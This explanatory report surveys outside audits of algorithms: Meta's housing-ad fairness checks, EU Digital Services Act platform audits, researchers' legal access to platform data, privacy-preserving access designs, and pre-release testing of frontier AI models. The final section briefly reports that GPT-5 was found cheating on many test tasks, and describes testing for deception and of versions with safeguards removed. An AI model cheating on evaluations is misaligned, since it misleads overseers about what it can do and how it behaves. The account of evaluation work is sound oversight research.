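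Coverage has a similar weakness, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. For race, the targets for larger ads allow 19% of them to exceed the 10% limit, and Meta is free to choose the largest. To gauge the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. If Meta had exempted ads at random, only about 19% of impressions would have been exempt.

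The 78.9% figure is hypothetical, and Imana and colleagues do not accuse Meta of doing this. They assume that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern to spending on political ads. The U.S. Department of Justice also said that VRS would run on every housing ad, so Meta is not necessarily leaving the permitted failures uncorrected.

Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against the idea that Meta favours small ads, because ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than all ads with at least 300. But most of the impressions may belong to ads with far more than 1,000. Guidehouse could settle the matter by comparing the sizes of ads that pass and ads that fail, as Imana and colleagues suggest, because the rows it receives from Meta already include the number of impressions.

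Other gaps come from the choice of groups. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) was written for the civil rights organisation Upturn, with feedback from two of the study's authors. It notes that VRS does not address disability, national origin or combinations of traits. Suppose an audience consists of equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, who all see the same number of ads. A landlord's ad shown only to Black women and white men would have a variance of zero for both sex and race. New York's hiring audits must report such combinations, but the housing settlement does not require them. According to RTTNews, Meta said in 2022 that its system would also match audiences by age, but the targets that Guidehouse checks cover only sex and race.

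Ebadolahi also wants a baseline that does not depend on past ad delivery. The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who have recently seen more ads. If Meta's ordinary system has been showing one group fewer ads, the share of the next housing ad that counts as fair for that group shrinks.

### The end of court oversight

The settlement was to last four years, so court oversight and Meta's duty to meet the targets and pay for a reviewer were due to end on June 27, 2026. If Meta had missed the targets, it would first have had to explain why and what it was doing about it. The matter could have gone through a formal dispute process, and eventually back to the judge, only after a second failure in a row.

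The outside test does not depend on the settlement. Anyone with an advertising account, a voter list and $40 can run another pair of ads and check whether the housing label still changes who sees them. Repeating all 36 pairs would cost about as much as before and also show whether the price of the correction has changed.

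## The European Union's yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an audit every year. Each audit covers nearly all of a company's duties under the law, from handling complaints to explaining how it recommends posts, whereas Meta's settlement required a reviewer for one advertising system for four years. Companies have published the audit reports since 2024, most recently in late 2026. The European Commission, which enforces the law on these companies, has made its own findings on some of the same duties, so outsiders can compare those findings with the auditors' opinions.

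### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor can demand

The audit rules apply to services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. In 2025 there were 25 of these, including Facebook, Google Search, Wikipedia and Zalando, according to *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of the audits. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). A service's duties begin four months after designation, and its first audit report is due within a year of the duties beginning, so these three should have theirs by about the end of 2027.

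Each platform chooses and pays its auditor, though the law calls these audits independent. Under Article 37, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the auditor must not sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

Auditors have a much stronger right of access than under New York's hiring law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires a platform to give the auditor all the data needed for the audit, including personal data, and access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. The platform must not influence the auditor's methods.

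But auditors don't have to use all this access. They must always test the company's internal controls (the checks it uses to monitor its own compliance) and analyse other evidence of whether it complies. They have to test an algorithm itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. The regulation's preamble, however, says that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, such as collecting data from the live service or trying to make the system fail.

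The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". These conclusions are given with reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Largely because of this rule, 19 of the 23 reports KPMG studied for 2025 had a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative.

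A platform that receives a less than positive opinion has a month to produce an implementation report on how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can refuse to follow them if it gives reasons.

### Auditing a company against its own benchmarks

The auditor bases the audit criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform meets these benchmarks but the auditor thinks they are too weak, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", according to the regulation's preamble. The rules are more demanding for Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. The auditor must judge whether the platform identified these risks appropriately and whether its measures against them are effective.

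PricewaterhouseCoopers' earlier work for Facebook shows what an audit of internal controls can miss. Facebook hired the firm because its 2012 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the firm concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance over the two years to February 2017. But in December 2015 Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned the scale of the leak from journalists and a whistleblower in March 2018. A company's controls can work as it describes them and still not stop a developer from misusing data the company has already let him collect.

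### What the public can read

A platform must publish its audit report, risk assessment and implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and anything that could weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. The Commission and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base receive the full text, with reasons for the cuts.

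Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, disclosing it could cause serious harm, and the interest that disclosure would harm deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in reading the information. The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* adds that a company can't claim confidentiality for a whole risk assessment and that unjustified redactions may break the law.

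Readers of the audit reports often can't tell how an auditor reached an opinion. KPMG found that some reports listed the testing method for each duty and others did not. FTI Consulting, which audited X in 2024, would not attach proof of its qualifications because anyone might read the report, but offered to share the proof confidentially on written request.

The Commission also refused to consider releasing X's 2023 risk assessment to a journalist who asked for it. Companies did not have to publish these assessments until 2024. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, the Commission's reasons included protecting X's commercial interests, an investigation and an independent audit. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, rejected the argument that such reports can be presumed secret, but the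 Commission did not follow her recommendation.

### How FTI judged X's explanation of its feed

Article 27 requires a platform to set out in its terms and conditions the main parameters of its recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. The platform must state the most significant criteria for recommending something and the reasons for their relative importance.

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024), which covers X from August 2023 to August 2024, gave a negative conclusion on the duty to explain the criteria and their importance. In its summary, FTI cites two pieces of evidence, X's terms and a separate page of rules and policies. It found that the terms did not adequately explain the parameters and that the other page was neither clear nor comprehensive enough. It advised X to add the criteria and their importance to its terms. Oddly, it gave a positive conclusion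 on the duty to set out the main parameters in those same terms.

This was a check of what X had published. The summary mentions no test of whether the explanation matched the code, though FTI's team included a machine-learning expert and had a legal right to access the systems. FTI also reported no measurement of the feed's effects, such as whether it favoured one party's posts. It criticised X for not fully assessing the systemic risks of each recommender system and for not monitoring those risks. FTI was judging X's procedures, and it found that X had not properly examined the effects either.

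Article 38 also requires platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system, so that users can avoid recommendations based on their personal data. FTI found that X had no such option for one system, Conversations, until shortly before the audit ended, and FTI had no chance to test the new option properly. FTI still concluded "positive with comments". That seems generous, because under the regulation's preamble comments should not concern compliance itself, and X had apparently broken the rule for most of the year.

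KPMG found no negative conclusions on either article in the 2025 reports. Auditors examined evidence of compliance directly, sometimes along with the company's controls, because no platform's controls were good enough to rely on alone. Their main remaining complaint was that platforms explained too little about how they weight the parameters. X published its ranking weights in August 2026, though this may be unrelated to the audit.

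### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

In this table, "preliminary" means that the company could still respond before the Commission decided:

| Platform and duty | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding | Had the auditor flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: no deceptive design | Negative (2024) | Breach (2025) | Yes, but for a different fault |
| X: searchable archive of adverts | Positive with comments (2024) | Breach (2025) | No |
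| X: public data for researchers | Positive (2024) | Breach (2025) | No |
| AliExpress: systemic risks | None (2024) | Fine over illegal products (2026) | Declined to say |
| TikTok: systemic risks | None (2024) | Preliminary breach (2026) | Declined to say |
| Pornhub: protecting minors | Negative (2025 and 2026) | Preliminary breach (2026) | Yes |
| Stripchat: protecting minors | Positive (2025) | Preliminary breach (2026) | No |

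The European Commission found the three breaches by X in a December 2025 decision and fined the company €120 million. FTI had flagged only one of them, in a report that came more than six weeks after the Commission sent X preliminary findings on all three on July 12, 2024.

On deceptive design, the Commission objected to X's "verified" checkmark, which had meant something different on the old Twitter. FTI's summary of its own finding says that X had no established, repeatable process for spotting manipulative design. It does not mention the checkmark.

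The advert archive is a clearer case of an auditor missing a breach. FTI noticed that searching it might be impractical and suggested improvements, but judged that X complied. The Commission found that the archive was neither properly searchable nor reliable. FTI didn't need special access to see this, because the archive has to be public, but it applied a lower standard than the Commission did. X then cited the audit's conclusions in its defence, without success.

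Auditors gave no opinion on systemic risks for AliExpress, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram in 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm its addictive design could cause.

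Meta's audits are harder to compare with the Commission's findings. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content. The opinions missing from the 2024 audits concerned separate duties on systemic risk, so their absence doesn't show whether the auditor had noticed the reporting problem. In 2025 the auditors gave no overall opinion on either service.

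### Pornhub's two failures and Stripchat's clean report

FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2025 it found that the site did not comply with its duty to protect minors. In March 2026 the Commission reached the same preliminary view of Pornhub and three other pornography sites, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos. According to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*, the Commission considered self-declared ages, blurred pages and warnings insufficient. The Star's *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines* (2026) quotes Pornhub's owner, Aylo, as saying these were "preliminary findings, not a final decision".

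Despite the audit and the Commission's finding, Pornhub again refused in its 2026 risk assessment to check ages across the whole site, arguing that checks would send people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), FTI rejected that reasoning and failed the site for a second year. The second audit is too recent for anyone to know whether it will have more effect than the first.

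Stripchat's auditor gave it a positive conclusion on every duty in 2025, and KPMG counts it as the only platform with a fully positive result that year. Months later, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat had breached its duty to protect minors. Auditors had little official guidance for most of the period they examined, because the Commission issued its guidelines on protecting minors only in July 2025. Most companies now compare their measures with those guidelines, according to Scott and Jahangir. That should make it harder for two auditors to reach opposite conclusions about similar sites.

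### Why auditors withhold opinions

The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. It says this is because the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

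The auditors' argument has some legal support, since the law lets them withhold an opinion if they explain why they could not reach one. But withholding an opinion removes a second check in the cases that worry regulators most, and an investigation followed by appeals can last for years. In 2024, FTI did give conclusions on duties under investigation, and stated that they did not prejudge the Commission's case. According to Albert, the Commission had not said by December 2025 whether it accepts the industry's approach.

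FTI was the only auditor in 2024 to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it to protect independence. But the episode illustrates the concern about platforms paying their auditors, because a platform that dislikes an opinion can hire a firm that is likely to withhold one. Pornhub, however, used FTI again after a bad report.

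Withheld opinions also make the trend look better. KPMG reports that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between 2024 and 2025, but its percentages appear to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. BDO reached no conclusion on systemic risk where FTI had reached negative ones, and this counted towards the improvement. Auditors also treated the same situation differently in their overall opinions. According to KPMG, the number of open investigations led auditors to give X a negative overall opinion, although it had no negative conclusion on any single duty, and to give Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

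### What the audits add

Auditors seem to be strictest where the law is precise. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. On the much vaguer duty to reduce systemic risks, 9% of conclusions were negative in 2025 and 43% were positive with comments. Albert found that in the first round the comments on systemic risk were mostly about paperwork. For example, when KPMG audited AliExpress, it recommended a clearer policy on when to assess a new feature's risks but did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment.

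Yearly audits reveal things that outsiders could hardly find out. FTI reported that X's compliance staff had struggled to assert their authority inside the company, and that accounts with large followings appeared to get different treatment when they broke the rules. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it. FTI had a legal right of access, but wrote that it collected less evidence in some areas because X considered the information commercially sensitive or legally privileged.

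The Commission is now using an audit to check that X repairs its advert archive and gives researchers the access they are entitled to. Under a plan the Commission accepted in July 2026, X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an external audit of them. This time it must carry out any recommendations in full. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the EU's board of national regulators had called X's audit measures insufficient, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points that X has to consider.

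## Researchers' access to platform data: from company permission to legal right

The auditors that platforms hire under the Digital Services Act have a legal right to see internal data. Academics had no such right for most of the history of social media and depended on what companies chose to share. One of the largest projects to rely on data shared this way studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Since October 2025, academics have been able to ask EU regulators to order platforms to hand over internal data, but regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

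### Meta's 2020 election project

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside academics. They designed the studies with Meta's researchers and registered their plans in advance. Meta covered the cost of collecting the data but did not pay the academics.

Only Meta's employees could handle the raw data. If Meta and the academics disagreed about an analysis or the wording of a paper, the academics who led the paper made the final decision. Meta could check drafts for breaches of privacy or the law, but it had agreed not to block a paper because of its findings. The pymetrics auditors had similar freedom to publish, but they could also read the company's code themselves.

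In July 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues published the project's test of the ranked feed in *Science*. For three months from late September 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users a newest-first feed and left the others with the ranked one. The study covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. The study found no significant change in their political knowledge, views on issues or feelings about the other party.

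Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as its independent observer. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". The academics knew too little about Meta's systems to be sure they were asking the right questions, and Meta's staff had no clear incentive to tell them everything.

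Around the election, Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that, because of these measures, the ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual during part of the experiment. They estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by about a quarter.

If so, the experiment compared a newest-first feed with a ranked feed that had unusually little misinformation. It could not show that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, though some readers might have thought it did. The results on political attitudes also apply to the ranked feed as it was in those months.

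Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They had warned in the paper that the findings might have been different outside a polarised campaign or with another ranking system. Meta also defended the project, and it had announced some of the emergency measures in 2020. But readers couldn't learn from the paper's general warning that the company changed the feed halfway through the study, or which way the change would push the results.

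### What outsiders lost, and what they risked

Meanwhile, researchers working without a company's invitation were losing access to platform data. In 2023, Twitter ended free academic access to its API, an interface that lets a program request data automatically. Meta closed CrowdTangle the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Journalists and academics had used it to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, is open to approved academics and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

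Researchers who collected data without a platform's help could lose their accounts. New York University's Ad Observatory gave volunteers a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. The company cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

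In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) write that in 2021 Facebook also threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, and that X has been especially aggressive in suing researchers. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch.

American law makes legal threats against researchers more effective. Consumer Reports' *New Paper*, a summary of its legal analysis, describes four ways to audit an algorithm from outside: reading source code, asking users to share their data, collecting public pages with a program (scraping) and creating fake accounts. A company's terms of service may forbid some of these methods. Researchers have also feared copyright claims over training data and prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress wrote to punish hacking.

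The courts have since reduced the risk of prosecution. Christo Wilson, who led the pymetrics audit, and another academic went to court because they wanted to test job sites with fake profiles. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service does not alone violate the act. The US Supreme Court also read the act narrowly the next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. But neither ruling stops a company from closing an auditor's accounts or suing for breach of contract, and few academics can afford to defend such a case.

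### Public data under Article 40(12)

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. One route, in paragraph 12, has since 2023 covered data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. A program can collect far more of these than a person could by scrolling.

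Researchers apply directly to the platform. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, protect the data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. They don't need a university post.

Under this right, the company still makes the first decision. A researcher who thinks a refusal was wrong can report it to a national regulator or the Commission. The Commission can open an investigation if it suspects a pattern of such refusals, but it will not rule on the individual case.

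### Non-public data under Article 40(4)

Paragraph 4 covers data that users cannot see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Its examples of such data include records of what each person saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Researchers could therefore request viewing records like those that Twitter's staff used to measure political amplification.

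Researchers first have to work out what data to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete, and researchers may request data that the catalogues omit. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who described the catalogues so far as highly superficial. Researchers who have never worked at a platform may therefore struggle to know what to request, as the academics in Meta's election project did.

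The lead researcher then applies through a Commission website. Everyone on the team must belong to a research organisation, which rules out most journalists. They must also declare their independence from commercial interests relevant to the project and promise to publish the results free of charge. In the application, the team describes its funding, the data it wants, why the research needs the data and how it will protect them. If similar data are available elsewhere, the team has to explain why those aren't good enough. Researchers outside the EU may apply.

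National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators assess the applications. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base, but the coordinator in the platform's country always makes the final decision. For most of the large platforms, this is the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researchers why it will not, though it can extend the deadline if it explains why.

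The platform then has 15 days to seek changes to the request. According to *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, it can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data or a substitute that would serve the same purpose. The regulation's preamble adds that commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

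If the coordinator rejects the changes, the platform can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and the outcome does not bind it. A platform that uses every stage can still cause a long delay:

| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, unless extended |
| Platform seeks changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
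| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

These add up to about eight months, and a court case could make the process longer.

The coordinator decides how the researchers get access. It can have the platform send them the data, or require them to work in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party. The environment must give each researcher a personal login, record what they do and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform has to supply the documents needed to understand the data, and it can't add its own rules on storage or restrict standard analytical tools unless the request mentions them.

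The coordinator publishes a summary of each request and its conditions. The regulation gives the platform no right to approve the researchers' conclusions, a right that companies have in some commissioned audits. But the conditions can include a non-disclosure agreement, and the underlying data may never leave the secure environment. Another team that wanted to check the results would probably have to apply for access itself.

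The regulation also does not require anyone to check that the data are complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the figures did not match a report the company had published separately. A researcher in a secure environment may have no second source to check the data against.

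### The first applications

The rules took effect on October 29, 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, when regulators met the platforms to discuss the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features.

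No application had succeeded by September 16, when Bruns reported on Weller's talk. So nearly eleven months after applications opened, none had been granted or fulfilled. The number of applications had probably risen since May.

At least one team has received a final decision. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is the account of researchers who requested data from TikTok on the day the application website opened. They applied through the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator rejected their request on February 19, 2026, around the end of the 80 working days. The Irish regulator found that they had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, it found that they had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests.

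Two of the applicants had already taken part in a trial of the procedure hosted by the European Research Council. But they applied before the Irish regulator issued its guidance, which came out in the same month as their rejection. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to unclear instructions, and later applicants should find it easier to supply the right documents.

Ireland's role could also slow the process. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator first because the Irish regulator expects many applications. The law firm Matheson reported in 2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any platform to provide data, though it expected the first order before long. No coordinator has sent platforms a request, so it is still unknown how they will use their right to seek changes.

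### The decision against X

The European Commission has enforced the right to public data more firmly. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The decision, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), was confidential, and its cover carried instructions to encrypt it and not to read it openly in public places. In January 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives said it had obtained the decision by subpoena, published a partly redacted copy and called it a "secret censorship decision". The Commission has since published the 181-page decision, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

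Marsh and Seiling went through the leaked copy. For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later had three employees working on them part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. Most of the figures on how many applications X accepted were blacked out, but one left visible showed a rate of 4.7% in May 2024.

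X had rejected applicants for reasons that the law does not recognise, such as living outside the EU or lacking an affiliation. This is stronger evidence of a breach than a low acceptance rate, which could also mean that many applicants were unqualified. X also interpreted "systemic risks" so narrowly that it could have rejected an American studying election interference around the world because only some of the posts concerned Europe. The Commission ruled that such research qualifies if it helps explain risks in the EU.

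X also steered rejected applicants towards its paid API. Approved researchers got access equivalent to a tier that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, which made it hard to argue that the data were too sensitive to share with academics.

The Commission also found that X could not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data, and said these researchers need not ask permission first. X may still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher would then have to prove she is eligible.

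In the plan that the European Commission accepted in July 2026, X promised free access, faster screening and terms that no longer ban scraping by eligible researchers. The changes are due by mid-January 2027. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that lifting a contractual ban does not oblige X to stop blocking scrapers by technical means. X also promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much.

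The Commission has also questioned whether companies other than X comply with this duty. AliExpress made binding promises about researchers' access in June 2025, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

### What approved researchers receive

Even researchers approved by a platform may get a distorted picture of it. Bekavac and Palmieri created fake accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They recorded every post that appeared in these accounts' Instagram Explore pages and TikTok For You feeds, then tried to retrieve the same posts through Meta's Content Library and TikTok's research API.

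Meta's library leaves out accounts with too few followers. That rule alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts in the study's recordings. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some had already had millions of views. A researcher who searched a month later for false claims about an election would miss many of the posts TikTok had removed, and so would underestimate how many people had seen such claims.

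The remaining posts came with less information. TikTok's research API supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser, and Meta's supplied 100 of 236 for an Instagram post. The missing fields include moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach, which an auditor of the algorithm would want. Some of the others are probably trivial, so the counts may exaggerate the loss.

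The shares might differ for real people, whose feeds respond to years of behaviour. But the test proves that both platforms were showing users posts that approved researchers could not get. Bekavac and Palmieri want X's auditor to make the same comparison. An auditor who checked only that X has an application form and charges no fee would miss such gaps.

### Comparing ways to give access

Privacy is a real concern with non-public data, since a list of everything a person has watched can reveal their health, religion or politics. Engineers have devised several ways to let researchers learn from such records without handing them over. Each suits some audit questions better than others:

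| Design | What the researcher gets | What it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Counts or rates for groups | How large is the gap between two groups? | Cannot examine the cause or a group nobody counted |
| Noisy totals | The same, with small random errors | The same, for large groups | Unreliable for small groups |
| Synthetic data | Artificial records that imitate real ones | Does my code run, and what fields exist? | Can hide real disparities |
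| Secure room | Real records that cannot leave | Why does a gap exist, and for whom? | Others cannot easily check the work |
| Remote queries | Answers to code run on real records | Any question the operator allows | Researcher may not notice faulty data |
| Cryptographic proof | Evidence that a stated calculation was done correctly | Did the promised model produce this score? | Says nothing about whether the model is fair |

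Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a platform suspends users who write in a minority language at a higher rate than other users. The platform has suspended 1,000 of 20,000 majority-language users and 10 of 200 minority-language users, which is 5% of each group. Publishing exact counts might expose someone, because anyone who already knew about nine of the ten could deduce that there was one more.

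Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for preventing this. It requires that adding or removing any one person changes the probability of each possible published result by no more than a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so one person can change the probability by at most about 11%. For a simple count, the platform can meet the standard by adding random noise from a suitable distribution with this standard deviation:

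noise = √2 ÷ ε = 1.41 ÷ 0.1, or about 14 people

If the group sizes are public, an error of 14 changes the majority's suspension rate by 0.07 percentage points and the minority's by 7 points, which is more than the minority's actual rate. The researcher could not tell whether the platform treats the minority fairly.

Further questions about the same people also use up the protection. If the researcher wants ten overlapping breakdowns, by age or region for example, the simplest method gives each a tenth of ε. The noise then rises to about 141 people, or 0.7 points even for the majority group. Noisy totals therefore work best for a few questions planned in advance.

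In simulated audits at Oxford, Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors with complete individual records were very unlikely to overstate or understate a gap between groups. Auditors with incomplete records could miss large gaps, particularly if the records were structured differently from the data the deployed system used.

Zaccour and colleagues simulated one of the simplest tasks in auditing, so their results can't establish how well these designs would work for a question such as why a feed favours one party. For flexible research, they recommend secure environments, in which researchers examine real records remotely or send in code without seeing the records. This recommendation is sensible, but it rests on argument because they did not simulate secure environments.

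Researchers who can only send in code depend heavily on whoever runs it, as the academics in Meta's election project did. Such researchers might never notice if half the users were missing from the data. The operator also has to limit what they ask. If they count the suspended users in a group of 200, then repeat the count without one named person, the difference reveals whether that person was suspended. Operators can block such pairs of queries or add noise to the answers.

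Cryptographic proofs could let a platform show that it used a particular ranking model without revealing the model. The platform would first publish a digital fingerprint of the model. Each time it scored a post, it could then produce a proof, which anyone could check, that the model with that fingerprint had calculated the score from particular inputs. In 2023 the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed this as a way to check that Twitter ran the code it had published.

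Such a proof would have caught a company that secretly swapped its model. It wouldn't show whether the model favours a party or whether the company gave it genuine data. Generating a proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself, so a platform would more realistically prove a random sample of its scores than all of them.

The EU's rules allow most of these designs, because the coordinator chooses the method for each request. That choice will greatly affect research on small groups, because the most protective methods can make them almost impossible to study.

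### Proposals in Britain and the United States

Britain has begun to create a right of its own. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to share information with researchers who study online safety. The Act leaves the main decisions, such as who qualifies and which data they can see, to those regulations. The media regulator Ofcom set out three broad options in July 2025. The government could clarify existing law, impose new duties on platforms with a regulator to enforce them, or set up an independent body to manage access.

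In September 2026 Boutopoulou was still calling for researchers to have better access to platform data. She works for a taskforce on data access set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded research programme. She gives the example of Meta, which has agreed, subject to court approval, to introduce time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. The British government expects similar protections for users in Britain. Without data from Meta, outside researchers would struggle to find out whether the limits reduce late-night use or teenagers simply turn them off.

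In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither Congress passed it. The bill would have required platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. It would also have protected researchers who followed privacy rules from lawsuits over the automated collection of public information.

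Consumer Reports proposes changes to computer-misuse, contract and copyright law, and legal protection for good-faith auditors. These changes would help researchers who can gather evidence themselves, such as the team behind the Ad Observatory. They would not by themselves give researchers viewing records or internal test results, which only the company holds. To get those, American researchers may have to use the European procedure, which is open to them if their work concerns risks in the EU.

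## Frontier AI models: confidential testing and what reaches the public

EU law lets academics request a platform's internal data, but outside researchers have no comparable right to examine an AI model before its release. Even ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act concerns a service already in public use. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, largely decide which outsiders can see a model before release and what they may publish about it.

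Four organisations do much of this testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, studies how well models work on their own and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research tests mainly for deception. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that also test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.

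### The terms of access

Testers learn little about what a model could do without its safeguards if it refuses every dangerous request. So developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST, its parent agency. The agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 also allow testing in classified settings, so the public may never see some of the results.

Testers also need information that testing cannot reveal. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, an AI that reviewed the model's reasoning found cheating on many tasks. OpenAI also answered what METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist", meant to confirm that the results were not misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but they were the company's own account.

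METR accepts no payment from developers for such work, though it does accept free use of their models, as it explains in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But the developer chooses METR and agrees what it will examine, so these are still commissioned audits. The terms of two METR reviews show how much they can vary:

| | Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
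|---|---|---|
| Time | About ten weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Main evidence | Internal documents and answers to questions | Raw records of what the agents did |
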